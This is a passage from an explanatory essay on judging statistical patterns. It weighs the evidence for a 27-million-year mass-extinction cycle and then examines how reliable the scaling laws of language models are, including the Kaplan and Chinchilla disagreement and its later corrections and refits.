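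Comparing the gaps instead of the dates removes the shared rise. The extinctions are 26, 29, 25, 53, 32, 17, 24 and 28 Myr apart, and the gaps between the primes are 1, 2, 2, 4, 2, 4, 2 and 4. The correlation between these gaps is only 0.27, and with eight pairs it would have to be about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation with the galactic crossings was only 0.01 higher than the one with the primes, which Bailer-Jones considers a very unstable basis for an astronomical theory of extinction. Sloan and Wolfendale (2017) also found, in *Mass extinctions over the last 500 myr*, that the Sun's movements through the galactic plane are too irregular to produce a sharply defined period.

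Statisticians have known about this problem for a century. In a letter to *American Scientist*, Stigler (2005) pointed to Udny Yule, a British statistician who asked in his 1926 presidential address to the Royal Statistical Society why "nonsense-correlations" arise between time series. They arise because neighbouring values are not independent, so a long series contains much less information than its length suggests. Two unrelated lists of 100 independent values typically have a correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative. For two unrelated random walks the figure is about 0.5, and making the walks longer does not reduce it.

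Stigler's letter also explains how the time scale helped create the 26 Myr extinction cycle. The Harland scale divided the 125 Myr between 238 and 113 Myr ago into 20 intervals, which would be 6.25 Myr each if equal. Rounding to whole numbers gave lengths of 7, 6, 6 and 6 Myr, a pattern that repeated every 25 Myr, five times in all.

A claimed trend should therefore be larger than a random walk with the same step sizes and limits would produce, and it should appear in data whose coverage has not changed. If someone claims that two trends are connected, the trends should match in their ups and downs as well as in their overall direction.

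## Is there a 27-million-year cycle after all?

The physicist Adrian Melott and the palaeontologist Richard Bambach have made the strongest case for the cycle since Raup and Sepkoski. *Nemesis Reconsidered* (Melott and Bambach, 2010) used genera instead of families, shorter time intervals and the 2004 time scale. It found a cycle of about 27 million years running through roughly 500 million years, twice the span of the 1984 study.

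They analysed Sepkoski's genera and the Paleobiology Database separately, and each showed a cycle within about 0.2 Myr of 27 Myr. They then combined the two in a cross-spectrum, which is high at a given cycle length only if both records have a strong wave of that length and the waves rise and fall together. The cross-spectrum had a sharp peak at 26.8 Myr, about five times the size of the fluctuations they attributed to noise, and the waves in the two databases were only 3 Myr out of step.

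Melott and Bambach calculated that two unrelated series would agree this closely by chance about twice in 100 trillion tries. But, as with the 62 Myr cycle, two records of the same history can agree even if that history has no cycle, so the evidence for a cycle has to come from the timing of the extinctions.

### Ten extinctions out of 19

They used 19 mass extinctions that Bambach had listed in his 2006 review. They drew a line every 27 Myr, with one at the end-Cretaceous extinction, and found that ten of the 19 extinctions fell within 3 Myr of a line. The time within 3 Myr of a line makes up 6 of every 27 Myr, or 22%, so about four of the extinctions would be expected to fall there by chance.

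The end-Cretaceous extinction was bound to fit because they had used it to place the lines. Leaving it out gives 9 hits out of 18. The chance of at least nine is

P = Σ C(18, k) (2/9)^k (7/9)^(18−k), summed from k = 9 to 18, which is 0.0088.

Melott and Bambach report this figure, which is correct if the end-Cretaceous was the only starting point they considered. They say they chose it because Raup and Sepkoski had used it, and only afterwards checked that it gave the most hits. If they had tried every starting point and kept the best, random dates would have produced ten or more hits about one time in ten.

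The 2012 time scale tested the cycle again, because it moved many boundaries by 1 Myr or more. Melott and Bambach (2013), in *Do Periodicities in Extinction—with Possible Astronomical Connections—Survive a Revision*, found that the cycle barely changed. Its length went from 27.13 to 27.21 Myr in Sepkoski's data and from 26.79 to 26.96 Myr in the Paleobiology Database. The p-value in Sepkoski's data was about 0.02, and the signal was slightly stronger than before, which they took as a sign that the cycle was real.

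Melott and Bambach also replaced the list of mass extinctions with a rule for selecting intervals. They used four versions of Sepkoski's data, which differed in how they treated poorly dated genera and genera found in only one interval. An interval qualified if all four versions showed a local peak in both the share of genera lost and the rate of loss per million years. Nineteen intervals in the last 470 Myr qualified, and again ten were within 3 Myr of one of the cycle's predicted dates. None was within 3 Myr of the midpoint between two predicted dates.

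Melott and Bambach give a p-value of 0.004 for ten hits out of 19, which is the binomial result with no allowance for fitting the cycle's timing. With the allowance they made in 2010, it would be 0.009 again. Both the cycle and the 19 intervals came from Sepkoski's data, so the count is not a fully independent test, as they acknowledge.

The result also depends on where they drew the line between large and small extinctions. Another 14 intervals just missed qualifying, with five to seven of the eight possible peaks. Only one of these fell near a predicted date, though chance alone would put about three there. Melott and Bambach suggest that the cycle makes borderline extinctions worse, so that those near a predicted date end up in the top group. That is possible, but they added this explanation after the fact. If we count both groups together, 11 of 33 intervals are near a predicted date,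 which would happen by chance about 10% of the time.

### Land animals and geological events

In 2020, Rampino, Caldeira and Yuhong Zhu reported a 27.5 Myr cycle in ten extinctions of land vertebrates over the last 300 Myr, at the 99% confidence level. Land fossils come from different rocks and different collectors, so they are a useful check on errors in the marine data. But eight of the ten extinctions coincided with marine ones, so if those marine extinctions happen to be evenly spaced, the land extinctions will be too.

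The following year they reported the same 27.5 Myr cycle, with 96% confidence, in 89 geological events, including volcanic eruptions, changes in sea level, episodes when the oceans lost oxygen, and extinctions on land and at sea. Like their 1992 study of 80 events, this one included the extinctions that had first suggested the cycle. Events in different categories can also share a cause. A huge eruption can warm the climate, remove oxygen from the sea and kill marine animals, and would then appear in the list several times. As with clusters of impact craters, a fair null model has to keep such groups together.

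### From a p-value to the probability of a cycle

None of these p-values is the probability that the cycle is real. To calculate that, we also need to know how often the test would detect a real cycle, and how likely a cycle seemed beforehand. Bailer-Jones did the calculation for the eight extinctions that Raup and Sepkoski used in 1986. He took the chance of detecting a real cycle as 0.55, from Heisler and Tremaine's simulations, and the chance of a false alarm at 26 Myr as 0.001. If a cycle and no cycle are equally likely to begin with, the probability of a cycle after the detection is

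0.55 / (0.55 + 0.001) = 0.998.

This support is weaker than it looks because Raup and Sepkoski had searched many cycle lengths. That search raises the false-alarm rate to 0.046 and lowers the probability to 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.046) = 0.92.

Bailer-Jones points out that even 0.92 is too high, because the calculation leaves out other explanations. Stigler and Wagner had shown that series with memory but no cycle can pass the same test. He doesn't quantify the effect, but to illustrate it, suppose such a series passes 20% of the time and that, if there is no cycle, the record is equally likely to be this kind of series or purely random. The overall false-alarm rate is then the average of 0.046 and 0.2, or 0.123.

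| Assumptions | False-alarm rate | Probability of a cycle beforehand | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random record, 26 Myr only | 0.001 | 50% | 99.8% |
| Random record, any cycle length | 0.046 | 50% | 92% |
| Record may have memory (assumed 20% rate) | 0.123 | 50% | 82% |
| The same, with a more sceptical starting point | 0.123 | 10% | 33% |

A starting probability of 50% is generous for a cycle with no known cause. Bailer-Jones also argues that a cycle of one particular length should start with a much lower probability than a cycle of any length. This is right, but it corrects for the same thing as the higher false-alarm rate, so making both corrections would penalize the search twice. If we divide the 50% equally among the 49 lengths tested in 1984, each gets about 1%. With the original false-alarm rate of 0.001, the odds of a 26 Myr cycle against no cycle are then about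 11 to 1, which gives the same 92% probability as before.

### Comparing the cycle with other models

In *Assessing the influence of the solar orbit on terrestrial biodiversity*, Feng and Bailer-Jones (2013) compared a periodic model directly with its rivals on newer data, using 18 extinctions from Bambach's 2006 review and other extinction records. Their simplest model made an extinction equally likely at any time in the last 550 Myr. In their periodic model, the probability of an extinction rose and fell in a smooth wave.

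Comparing each model's best fit would favor the wave, because a wave can always be adjusted to fit better than a constant. They therefore tried many combinations of cycle length and timing, calculated how probable each made the observed dates, and averaged those probabilities. This average is called the evidence for a model, and the ratio between two models' evidence is the Bayes factor.

For example, suppose 1% of the possible waves make the data 50 times as probable as the constant model does, while the other 99% make them only 0.3 times as probable. The average is 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 0.3, or about 0.8, so the periodic model as a whole does slightly worse than the constant one. If we had good reason beforehand to consider only the best tenth of the waves, the average would be about 5.3.

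The table shows some of Feng and Bailer-Jones's results for the 18 extinctions. All the figures are relative to the constant model, and they required a Bayes factor of 10 before preferring one model to another.

| Model | Bayes factor (average fit) | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic wave | 0.62 | 255 |
| Periodic wave plus a constant background | 0.80 | 45 |
| Density of stars along the Sun's orbit | 0.65 | 3.0 |
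| Rising or falling trend | 0.019 | 0.36 |

The periodic wave fit very well at its best parameter values, but averaged over all the values tried, it did slightly worse than the constant model. Its Bayes factor of 0.62 is hardly evidence against a cycle, but it gives no reason to believe in one. For the two continuous records of extinction rates, almost all the models had Bayes factors close to 1, meaning they scored about the same as the constant model. The constant model is plainly wrong for those records because the rates vary a great deal, so the test did little to separate good explanations from bad ones.

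Melott and Bambach objected that averaging over every cycle length from 10 to 100 million years, and every possible timing, would hide any real cycle. They argued that new research should test the specific cycle proposed in earlier work. They also applied the Akaike information criterion to the best fits and calculated an 89.5% probability that the periodic wave was the best of the 19 models.

The Akaike result is weaker support than it looks. The best-fitting wave had a period of about 60 Myr, so its high score is not evidence for a 27 Myr cycle. The criterion also penalizes the search only lightly. The penalty for fitting a period and a timing is a factor of e², or about 7, whereas the average fit was about 400 times worse than the best one. Most waves fitted badly, and the criterion doesn't account for how precisely a wave had to be adjusted to fit well.

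In *Evidence for periodicities in the extinction record?*, Bailer-Jones and Feng (2013) replied that they had tried concentrating on the cycle lengths others had claimed. This raised the evidence for a cycle modestly, but not enough to favour one. They added that if the periodic model is allowed to start close to its best fit, competing models should be too. They concluded that nothing in the data required a cycle, but they did not rule one out.

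Averaging over all the other cycles is too severe only if separate data had already pointed to a 27-million-year cycle, so whether it is fair depends on how much of the data was really separate.

Raup and Sepkoski found their cycle in extinctions from the last 250 Myr, so only older extinctions can test it independently. The dates listed by Feng and Bailer-Jones allow a rough test. If each extinction happened at the end of its interval, ten are older than the end-Permian extinction, and four of those fall within 3 Myr of the lines that Melott and Bambach drew in 2010. At least four would fall that close by chance 16% of the time. Feng and Bailer-Jones treat the end-Ordovician extinction as one event, but Melott and Bambach count it as two. Counting it as two gives five matches out of 11, and the probability of at least that many by chance is 7.5%. The older extinctions give some support to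 the cycle, but much less than the full list does.

### When in an interval did the extinctions happen?

Part of the disagreement was about dates. Feng and Bailer-Jones put each extinction in the middle of its interval, while Melott and Bambach put it at the end. For an interval 9 Myr long, the two dates differ by 4.5 Myr, a sixth of the cycle. Because the intervals vary in length, the choice shifts some dates more than others, which can make a real cycle harder to detect.

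When Melott and Bambach used interval midpoints and the 2004 time scale, the p-value in Sepkoski's data rose from 0.02 to 0.2. They had a good reason to prefer interval ends, since a 2005 study by Michael Foote found that extinctions were concentrated there. But the cycle is significant only with the better dates, so a modest error in those dates could be enough to create or hide it.

They also argued that Feng and Bailer-Jones had overstated the uncertainty in the dates. The end-Cretaceous extinction, for example, has been dated to within about 0.05 Myr. Bailer-Jones and Feng replied that their uncertainties were already small, from 0.6 to 2.4 Myr, and that reducing them hardly changed the result. Shifting all the dates by the same amount would not matter either, because they had averaged over every possible timing. But they had not tested the effect of moving each extinction by a different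 amount, which was the more serious part of the objection.

### How much depends on five extinctions

Sloan and Wolfendale, working with Anatoly Erlykin and David Harper, published the next challenge in 2017. They generated 1,000 random extinction records and found that 10% had a stronger peak than the one near 27 Myr in the real data. When they ignored the size of each extinction and used only the dates, 60% did. They also found the peak only in the last 250 Myr and not between 270 and 470 Myr ago. Melott and Bambach had reported a 27 Myr peak in Sepkoski's data from before 250 Myr ago, so the two groups disagree about the part of the record that matters most for an independent test.

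That same year, Melott and Bambach responded that the peak was significant at the 98% level. They added that 11 of their 19 intervals fell within a single quarter of the cycle, which would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time.

Erlykin and colleagues then pointed out that the 98% figure relied on the assumption of strong red noise, which had produced so many false alarms when they tested the software on random series. They also showed that the significance depended on how they made the random records. It was 92% when they shuffled the extinctions after subtracting the long-term decline, and 66% when they shuffled them before. Other reasonable choices gave values between 69% and 99.6%. They argued that 136 data points were too few to determine the significance precisely enough to settle the question.

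They then removed the points four at a time, trying all 13.6 million combinations, to see which ones the cycle depended on. The peak survived every removal that left five particular extinctions in place, but disappeared without those five: the end-Ordovician, two in the Permian, the end-Triassic and the end-Cretaceous.

This shows that the result rests on about five events, not 136. It does not prove that the cycle is false, because if a cycle caused the largest extinctions, removing them would also remove the evidence for it. Six extinctions in the data each killed more than 38% of genera, and five of them fell within the same 29% of the cycle. Erlykin and colleagues put the chance of this at 0.9% if the position of that 29% is fixed in advance. If it could be anywhere in the cycle, the chance is between 11% and 15%, before allowing for a search through other cycle lengths.

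The same problem affects the count of 11 intervals out of 19. Four of the 11 were among the five extinctions used to derive the cycle, so they were bound to line up with it. Without those four, 7 of 15 intervals fall in the chosen quarter, and the p-value rises from 0.2% to 5.7%.

Erlykin and colleagues also argued that four of the five extinctions had causes on Earth, such as volcanic eruptions or an ice age, which are unlikely to recur at regular intervals. This is their weakest argument, because Rampino and Caldeira dispute its premise and claim that large eruptions do recur regularly.

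### A companion star

A known cause would make the cycle much easier to believe. The most famous proposal is that the Sun has an unseen companion star, Nemesis, which disturbs the Oort cloud, a vast and distant swarm of comets, on each orbit.

The length of the cycle determines the size of its orbit. A small companion's average distance from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance, is its orbital period in years raised to the power of two thirds. For a 27-million-year orbit, that is 90,000 times the Earth's distance, or about 1.4 light years. The Sun's pull is so weak there that passing stars and the Galaxy's gravity would keep changing the orbit.

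The Nemesis hypothesis therefore predicts an irregular cycle. Jack Hills estimated in 1984 that passing stars would change the period by about 4% per orbit. Because these random changes partly cancel out, they would add up to about 4% × √18.5, or 17%, over the 18 or 19 orbits in 500 Myr. Piet Hut included the pull of the Galaxy and estimated about 20% over 250 Myr, which scales to 28% over 500 Myr. Melott and Bambach give the range as 15% to 30%.

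Such a drift would broaden the peak at 27 Myr or split it in two. Melott and Bambach found a single narrow peak, and they estimated from the timing of the extinctions that the period had varied by less than 2%. They concluded that Nemesis could not be the cause. So the data that best support the cycle also count against its best-known explanation, and without the cycle there is no reason to propose Nemesis.

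However, the narrow peak is not extra evidence for a cycle. The record used for the cross-spectrum was 444 Myr long, and in a record that long even a chance peak near 27 Myr would be only about 27²/444, or 1.6 Myr, wide.

Direct searches have not found a companion to the Sun either. In 2014 the astronomer Kevin Luhman searched infrared images from NASA's WISE space telescope for a nearby object whose position shifted as the Earth went round the Sun. By one estimate, he would have seen a planet like Jupiter at up to 82,000 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Even a very small companion star would be far brighter than such a planet, and he found none.

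### The Sun's path through the Galaxy

The other main proposal is that the Sun moves up and down through the crowded central plane of the Galaxy as it orbits, and that each crossing disturbs the comets. One crossing every 27 Myr requires a full oscillation of 54 Myr, which Melott and Bambach consider too short to fit most estimates. The timing is also wrong, because the Sun crossed the plane within the last million years or so, but the extinction cycle last peaked about 11 Myr ago.

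Researchers disagree about how regular the crossings are. Feng and Bailer-Jones simulated thousands of possible orbits through a smooth model of the Galaxy, and in about 90% of them the intervals between crossings varied by no more than 10%. Sloan and Wolfendale estimated a variation of at least 20%, because the density of stars varies by about 40% along the Sun's orbit and the interval depends on the square root of the density. In their simulations, a variation of more than 5% was enough to hide a 27 Myr peak in the noise, so even many of the orbits in the smooth model would be too irregular to explain the narrow peak that Melott and Bambach found.

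In 2014 the physicists Lisa Randall and Matthew Reece proposed that a thin disc of dark matter lies in the Galactic plane and triggers comet impacts as the Sun passes through. Such a disc could give the comets a sharper push at each crossing, but Sloan and Wolfendale point out that it could also make the Sun's oscillation less regular. Rampino and Caldeira have suggested that slow movements of the Earth's mantle set off eruptions at regular intervals. This would fit the evidence that volcanoes caused several of the largest extinctions, but nobody has identified a process in the mantle that stays regular for hundreds of millions of years.

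### Where the dispute stands

The 27 Myr cycle has been neither established nor ruled out. It has survived two revisions of the time scale and appears in two databases, which is more support than most other claimed cycles have. But the low p-values depend on a disputed noise model or on extinctions that helped define the cycle, and the older extinctions that could test it independently support it only weakly. With no convincing cause either, chance is the more likely explanation. Anyone who claims a pattern should fix its period, timing and test in advance, count only the data that played no part in choosing them, and report how few observations they would have to remove to make the pattern disappear.

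## How firm are the scaling laws of AI models?

Researchers can test a scaling law by training another model and checking whether it falls on the curve. They have corrected the two best-known laws this way.

A language model estimates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Scaling laws describe the model's prediction error, called its loss. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions give a lower loss, and a loss of 2 means that p was typically about 14%.

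### The formula and how researchers fit it

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the formula that most researchers now use:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training text, because what a writer will say next is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training text.

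Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted the formula's five constants to the observed losses. They measured errors on a logarithmic scale, squaring small ones but counting large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few bad runs could not dominate the fit. Fitting of this kind can get stuck on a poor solution, so they started it from 4,500 combinations of constants and kept the best result.

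Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. According to the formula, the best model size for a budget of C operations is proportional to C^a, where a = β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, and the model and its training text should grow at the same rate.

### Two laws with different advice

Two years earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had reached a different conclusion in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power of model size, data and computing power, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. They found that the best model size grew as computing power raised to the power a, with a equal to 0.73, so a developer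 with ten times the computing power should train a model more than five times as large on less than twice as much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate a, the exponent that relates the best model size to the computing budget, and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. On these figures, when the budget grows tenfold, the model and its training text should each grow about threefold. Many large models of the time were therefore too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

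DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The new analysis implied that a model a quarter of the size, trained on at least four times as much text, would do better with the same amount of compute. The team trained one, called Chinchilla, and it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. This tested the analysis on new data, but it compared only two large models. It showed that the new advice was better but did not establish that the fitted constants were right.

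### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length. Two later studies found that using the same schedule made little difference.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the gap to how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding layers, which turn tokens into numbers. These layers hold a large share of a small model's parameters but a negligible share of a large one's, and most of Kaplan's models were small. Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from Hoffmann's formula, using Kaplan's range of model sizes and way of counting. They got values of a between 0.74 and 0.78,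 close to Kaplan's 0.73, even though the formula implied about 0.5. Stigler and Wagner had checked the extinction cycle in a similar way, by running the test for it on series with no cycle.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result by training models on two collections of text. They then changed the training and the accounting step by step.

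| Change | a, OpenWebText2 | a, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the computing cost of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and other settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

(Kaplan's own figure was 0.88 before a correction for batch size brought it down to 0.73.)

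The warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the smallest models should have trained in total. Those models needed extra text to finish it, which made small models seem to need more data than they do. As a result, the best model size seemed to rise more steeply with compute than it does.

None of these errors produced a bad fit. In Porian's reproduction of Kaplan's method, a straight line on a logarithmic plot explained at least 99.8% of the variation in the best model size, slightly more than in the corrected version. The errors were systematic and shrank smoothly as models grew, so they changed the slope without scattering the points, and the close fit was no evidence that the slope was right.

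### A refit from a published plot

Hoffmann's own constants also needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a figure in Hoffmann's paper. Each dot's position gave the model's size and training budget, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs, dropped five outliers and refitted the formula.

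| Constant | Published | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The published confidence intervals had been a clue that something was wrong. For a, the third method gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated a range about 50 times wider from their 240 runs. Since uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, the published interval would have required about 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000, but Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500.

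One of the lead authors later confirmed that the team's program had caused the problem by averaging the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the search stopped before finding the best constants. The search also stopped early each time the team refitted the formula to a random selection of runs to measure the uncertainty, so the constants barely moved from their starting values and looked extremely certain.

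For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the two sets of constants give

published: L = 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 = 1.92

refitted: L = 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.97

The same calculation for a smaller and a larger model shows how the forecasts separate.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss, published constants | Loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 |
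| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.79 | 1.88 |

The forecasts from the published and refitted constants agree for the small model, which is well within the range of the data. For the largest model, the published constants predict a loss of 1.79. According to the refitted constants, no model of this kind could reach that, because the lowest possible loss, E, is 1.82.

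The effect on the advice was milder, because loss changes slowly near the best choice of parameters and tokens. For Gopher's computing budget, the published constants recommend about 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, while the refitted ones recommend 72 billion and 1.3 trillion, almost exactly what Chinchilla used. If the refitted constants are right, a developer who followed the published ones would waste only about 11% of the budget. By the same formula, Gopher used about twice the computing power it needed. Advice on how to split a budget can therefore remain useful despite errors that would make a long-range forecast of the loss badly wrong.

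### Would another curve fit as well?

The extinction cycle looked strong when compared with shuffled data, but weaker when compared with better null models. A power law also needs to be compared with good alternatives. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, sets out a procedure for data such as the sizes of cities. Researchers first check whether a power law is plausible, then compare it with other curves by how probable the data are under each. *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) explains that if the data are about equally probable under two curves, they can't be used to choose between them. The same procedure applies to scaling laws, but the exact tests do not, because a scaling law is a curve fitted to losses rather than a distribution of sizes.

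The simplest alternative is a power law with no floor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted one, although they noted that the improvement had to flatten out eventually. The two forms are easy to tell apart over a wide enough range. With 20 tokens per parameter, the refitted formula gives losses of 3.44, 2.53 and 2.13 for models with 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters. A power law with no floor that fits the first two points predicts 1.86 for the third, which is about 13% too low. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving out the floor can make the exponent look less than half its true size.

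The same study compared power laws with exponential curves, giving each a floor below which the loss could not fall. When fitted to loss against the amount of data, the best power law had a squared error 50 to 100 times smaller than the best exponential, which convincingly rules out that one alternative. The study also trained models to predict random walks on networks, and their losses followed power laws about as closely as losses on real language do. A good power-law fit is therefore not evidence of anything special about language or intelligence.

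A bent power law, whose slope changes at one or more points, is harder to rule out. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reports that such curves extrapolate quite accurately and usually need few bends, but acknowledges that with enough bends the formula can fit any smooth curve. Each bend adds three adjustable constants, according to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), so a closer fit to the same points proves little. A formal comparison can account for the extra constants, as Hunt's did for fossil lineages. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) applied the same kind of criterion to models that predict the properties of materials, and selected a bent curve for the amount of data and a curve with a floor for the number of parameters. None of these comparisons could detect a bend beyond the largest model trained so far.

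Even among smooth curves, the best formula is still in dispute. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version in which the size and data terms interact:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

On one large set of runs, the new formula, which has an extra constant, explained only slightly more of the variation in loss than Hoffmann's did (99.8% versus 99.5%). For models larger than those used in the fit, its errors were about a third as large as those of Hoffmann's formula. On the predictions furthest from the data, the two formulas' errors were nearly the same.

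The constants can remain uncertain even if everyone agrees on the formula. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula to four real sets of runs by the usual method and then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the computing power of the largest run. Depending on the data set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computing power needed to reach a given loss.

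Part of this spread came from the usual fitting method, which left errors 2% to 180% above the smallest possible. Better searches would reduce the spread but might not eliminate it. In an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit differed by a factor of 75.

These factors are extremes rather than a likely range of error, and they are so large partly because the curve is almost flat near its floor. For the trillion-parameter model in the table, lowering the loss by another 0.01, about half a percent, would take nearly three times the computing power. So a forecast that predicts the loss quite accurately can still be almost useless for estimating the computing power needed to reach it.

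### Choices that researchers do not report

The extinction cycle changed with the choice of peaks, time scale and trend. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) looked for similar choices in 51 papers on scaling. Of these, 45 gave a numerical law, but only 28 described how they fitted it, 19 shared analysis code and 17 provided the models or their scores. Most papers that reported their number of data points had fewer than 50, and most of the 51 reported no meaningful check of the law.

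Li and colleagues then refitted the formula, changing one choice at a time. The estimated best ratio for large budgets was below 18 tokens per parameter when they used only models with at most 18, and above 22 when they used only models with at least 22. Raup's cycle in magnetic reversals had similarly depended on the length of the record.

The result also depended on where the search for the best fit started. When Li and colleagues fitted the recovered Chinchilla data starting from Hoffmann's published constants, they got almost the same constants, although a search from many starting points found a better fit. A researcher who expected the published answer could easily have taken the match as confirmation.

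Some studies get more data by measuring each model several times during training. Those measurements are not independent, because a model doing unusually well halfway through will probably still be doing well a little later. Counting them as separate runs makes a scaling law look more certain than it is, like counting three pieces of one asteroid as three impacts.

Another common choice is to train every model with the same number of tokens per parameter, often 20. With the refitted constants, the size and data terms for a model with 1 billion parameters are almost identical, at 0.357 and 0.356. If the model and its training text both grow tenfold, the terms fall to 45% and 43% of those values. Such runs can be used to estimate the sum of the two terms but provide very little information about either one. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*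 (2026), formulas fitted to runs with a single ratio did poorly at other ratios, where Hoffmann's formula explained 78% of the variation in loss on average and Kaplan's only 50%.

This is a practical problem because many developers now deliberately depart from that ratio. The 20-to-1 rule minimizes only the cost of training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these developers train small models on far more text than the rule recommends because small models are cheaper to run.

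The recommended ratio of text to parameters is less fragile. Mlodozeniec and Frei cite a 2025 re-evaluation by Schaeffer and colleagues, which found that the ratio holds up fairly well despite the discrepancies in Hoffmann's paper. Hoffmann's first two methods had also given about 20 tokens per parameter before anyone found the error in the third. All three methods used overlapping sets of runs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate experiments would be. However, Porian's team reached nearly the same exponent with its own models and different text.

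### From loss to useful abilities

People usually care about a model's loss only as a guide to whether it can answer questions or write programs, and the evidence for scaling laws is weakest for such abilities. Forecasts of these abilities usually assume that the score on a task changes linearly with some simple transformation of the loss.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked whether scores improve predictably as loss falls, using 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, they got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend. A researcher who presented only the 18 tasks would introduce a serious selection effect, making scaling look more reliable than it was across all 46.

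The choice of text for measuring loss could reverse a comparison. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two text collections, RedPajama and C4, using CoQA, a test of questions about a passage. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models seemed to do better at a given loss, but when they measured it on computer code, the C4 models came out ahead.

The 39% comes from one set of tasks and one project's models, and a missing trend can be due to low statistical power, so the figure doesn't measure the share of all abilities that are predictable. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, but another group with a wider range of losses did show one.

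Loss predicts ability better when models have more in common. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when their loss is the same, even if their size and design differ. Averages over many tasks are also steadier than single scores. Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse in only four. A developer who scales up a fixed recipe can therefore expect broad improvement, but cannot expect to know the score on a particular test.

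### Forecasts made before training

The best evidence for a scaling law is a correct forecast for a model much larger than any used to fit it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this the main standard, ahead of the formula's elegance, and recommends checking whether the remaining errors look random or follow a pattern. One of the four data sets that Mlodozeniec and Frei used came from Delphi, a 2026 project whose report is titled "Scaling laws that extrapolate 300x past the fit". One accurate forecast at that distance would rule out the curves that missed the large run, but it would not remove the ambiguity Mlodozeniec and Frei found, because several of the curves that fit the small runs may also fit the large one.

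Much of the recent growth in training has been in reinforcement learning, where a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Its scaling laws are newer, and researchers have tested them over narrower ranges of computation. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study how the share of problems solved rises with training. That share cannot exceed 100%, so the study fitted an S-shaped curve that levels off. It fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of one run and extended it to 100,000. The later results followed the forecast closely, but it only doubled the range of the data.

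*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) checked its predictions separately at 10 times the computing power used for fitting, then used them to set up one run at 100 times. The study could compare that run's result with the forecast, but it lacked the resources for the other runs needed to show that the recommended model size and settings were the best at that scale.

These laws also describe only training. Developers can improve a finished model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, and a formula for training loss does not include that gain. For ordinary training on text, the evidence is strong that loss falls smoothly with scale while the training recipe stays the same, and different teams have repeated that result with different data and code. A forecast at 10 times the tested scale deserves a good deal of trust, but one at several hundred times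 should include the full range of curves that fit the data.

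## Do AI abilities appear suddenly at a certain scale?

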